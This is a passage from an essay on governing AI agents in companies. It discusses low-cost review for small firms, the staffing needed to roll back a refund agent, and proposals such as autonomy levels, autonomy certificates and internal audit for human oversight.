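A company with 15 employees has no audit committee and can't pay two reviewers. Its owner may also manage the agent program. But several of the rules need no extra staff. The owner can put expiry dates in a calendar, keep the original limits on one page and ask the bank to enforce a daily cap that the owner and the outside accountant can raise only together.

For the rest, the company could hire a reviewer for half a day each month or exchange reviewers with another small company. An exchange costs little and brings in someone who knows similar work, but the two companies might go easy on each other. SUBSAFE's audits carry the same risk. With three companies, the first could review the second, the second the third, and the third the first, so that no two review each other.

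The threshold calculation can mislead a small company because it considers only average costs. A loss of $200,000 might put the company out of business, so the owner should order a rollback at a lower risk than the calculated threshold.

### When nobody is left to do the work

A rollback returns work to people the company may no longer employ. Roytburg reports that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and argues that it then needed more people to oversee AI. Her article doesn't show that the cuts caused any of the outages. Still, companies that adopt agents to save on staff may lose the ability to operate without the agents.

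Suppose that after a rollback at the refund company, clerks would have to approve 6,000 refunds a month, at about five minutes each. That is 500 hours of work, or roughly four full-time clerks. If the company has dismissed all its clerks, customers could wait weeks, and the rollback might cost $400,000 a week instead of $40,000. A rollback would then be worth its cost to the whole company only if the weekly risk of fraud were above 8 percent, so the company would have the same reason to wait that the manager had before.

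The company can avoid this by keeping four people who know the work, even if they spend most of their time on something else. Once every three months, they could process refunds for a day with the agent switched off. This would keep them in practice and show the reviewers how long a rollback takes. If the company can keep only two, they could approve about 3,000 refunds a month, and the reviewers should plan a partial rollback that sends them the riskiest half of the refunds.

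Rolling back an agent is harder when it does work that people at the company never did by hand. If it translates customers' letters from 30 languages, for example, the company has no clerks who can take the work back. For such work, the company should decide before the launch what it would stop offering during a rollback.

### Other published proposals

Subbarayalu sets a separate level for each of an agent's actions instead of one for the whole agent. Her five levels run from recommending something to leaving the final step entirely to a person. She puts external payments and written commitments at the fourth level, where the agent prepares the action and a named person approves it. Under her scheme, the refund agent would probably never have paid even $50 without a person's approval. Requiring approval is safer, but for small refunds it may cost more than the fraud it prevents.

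She also proposes regular recertification and conditions for reducing an agent's authority, but she wants a human review before anyone reduces or restores authority after an anomaly. This prevents hasty decisions, but the agent could keep its permissions while people discuss them. The charter lets a reviewer lower the limit immediately and leaves the longer discussion for the appeal and the decision to restore authority.

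Passi and Singh think companies should specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials, inspect its records and contest its output before anyone relies on it. Had the refund company followed their advice, someone there would have had these powers. They say less about whom that person should report to. If that person had reported to the program manager, the six exceptions might have happened anyway.

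The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates. An outside body would evaluate an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its technical design and where it works. A certificate would give the refund company a limit on its agent's autonomy that its own manager could not raise. But companies change an agent's permissions much more often than an outside body could test them, so the certificate would have to list those permissions and lapse when one of them changed. The refund agent's certificate would have lapsed in November. It would also matter who chose and paid the certifier, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed.

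In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett proposes that developers of the most advanced models set up internal audit, which is already common in large companies. Internal auditors assess whether the company manages its risks well. They work for the company but are independent of its senior managers and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors add friction and that senior managers can capture them.

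A company that deploys agents could use its internal auditors in the same way, but they may not be the right people to order rollbacks. Auditors normally stay out of the decisions they assess, and an auditor who had lowered the refund limit could not impartially judge whether that was right. They are better placed to check the reviewers. Once a year, they could examine what the agent did after each rollback that the reviewers considered but did not order.
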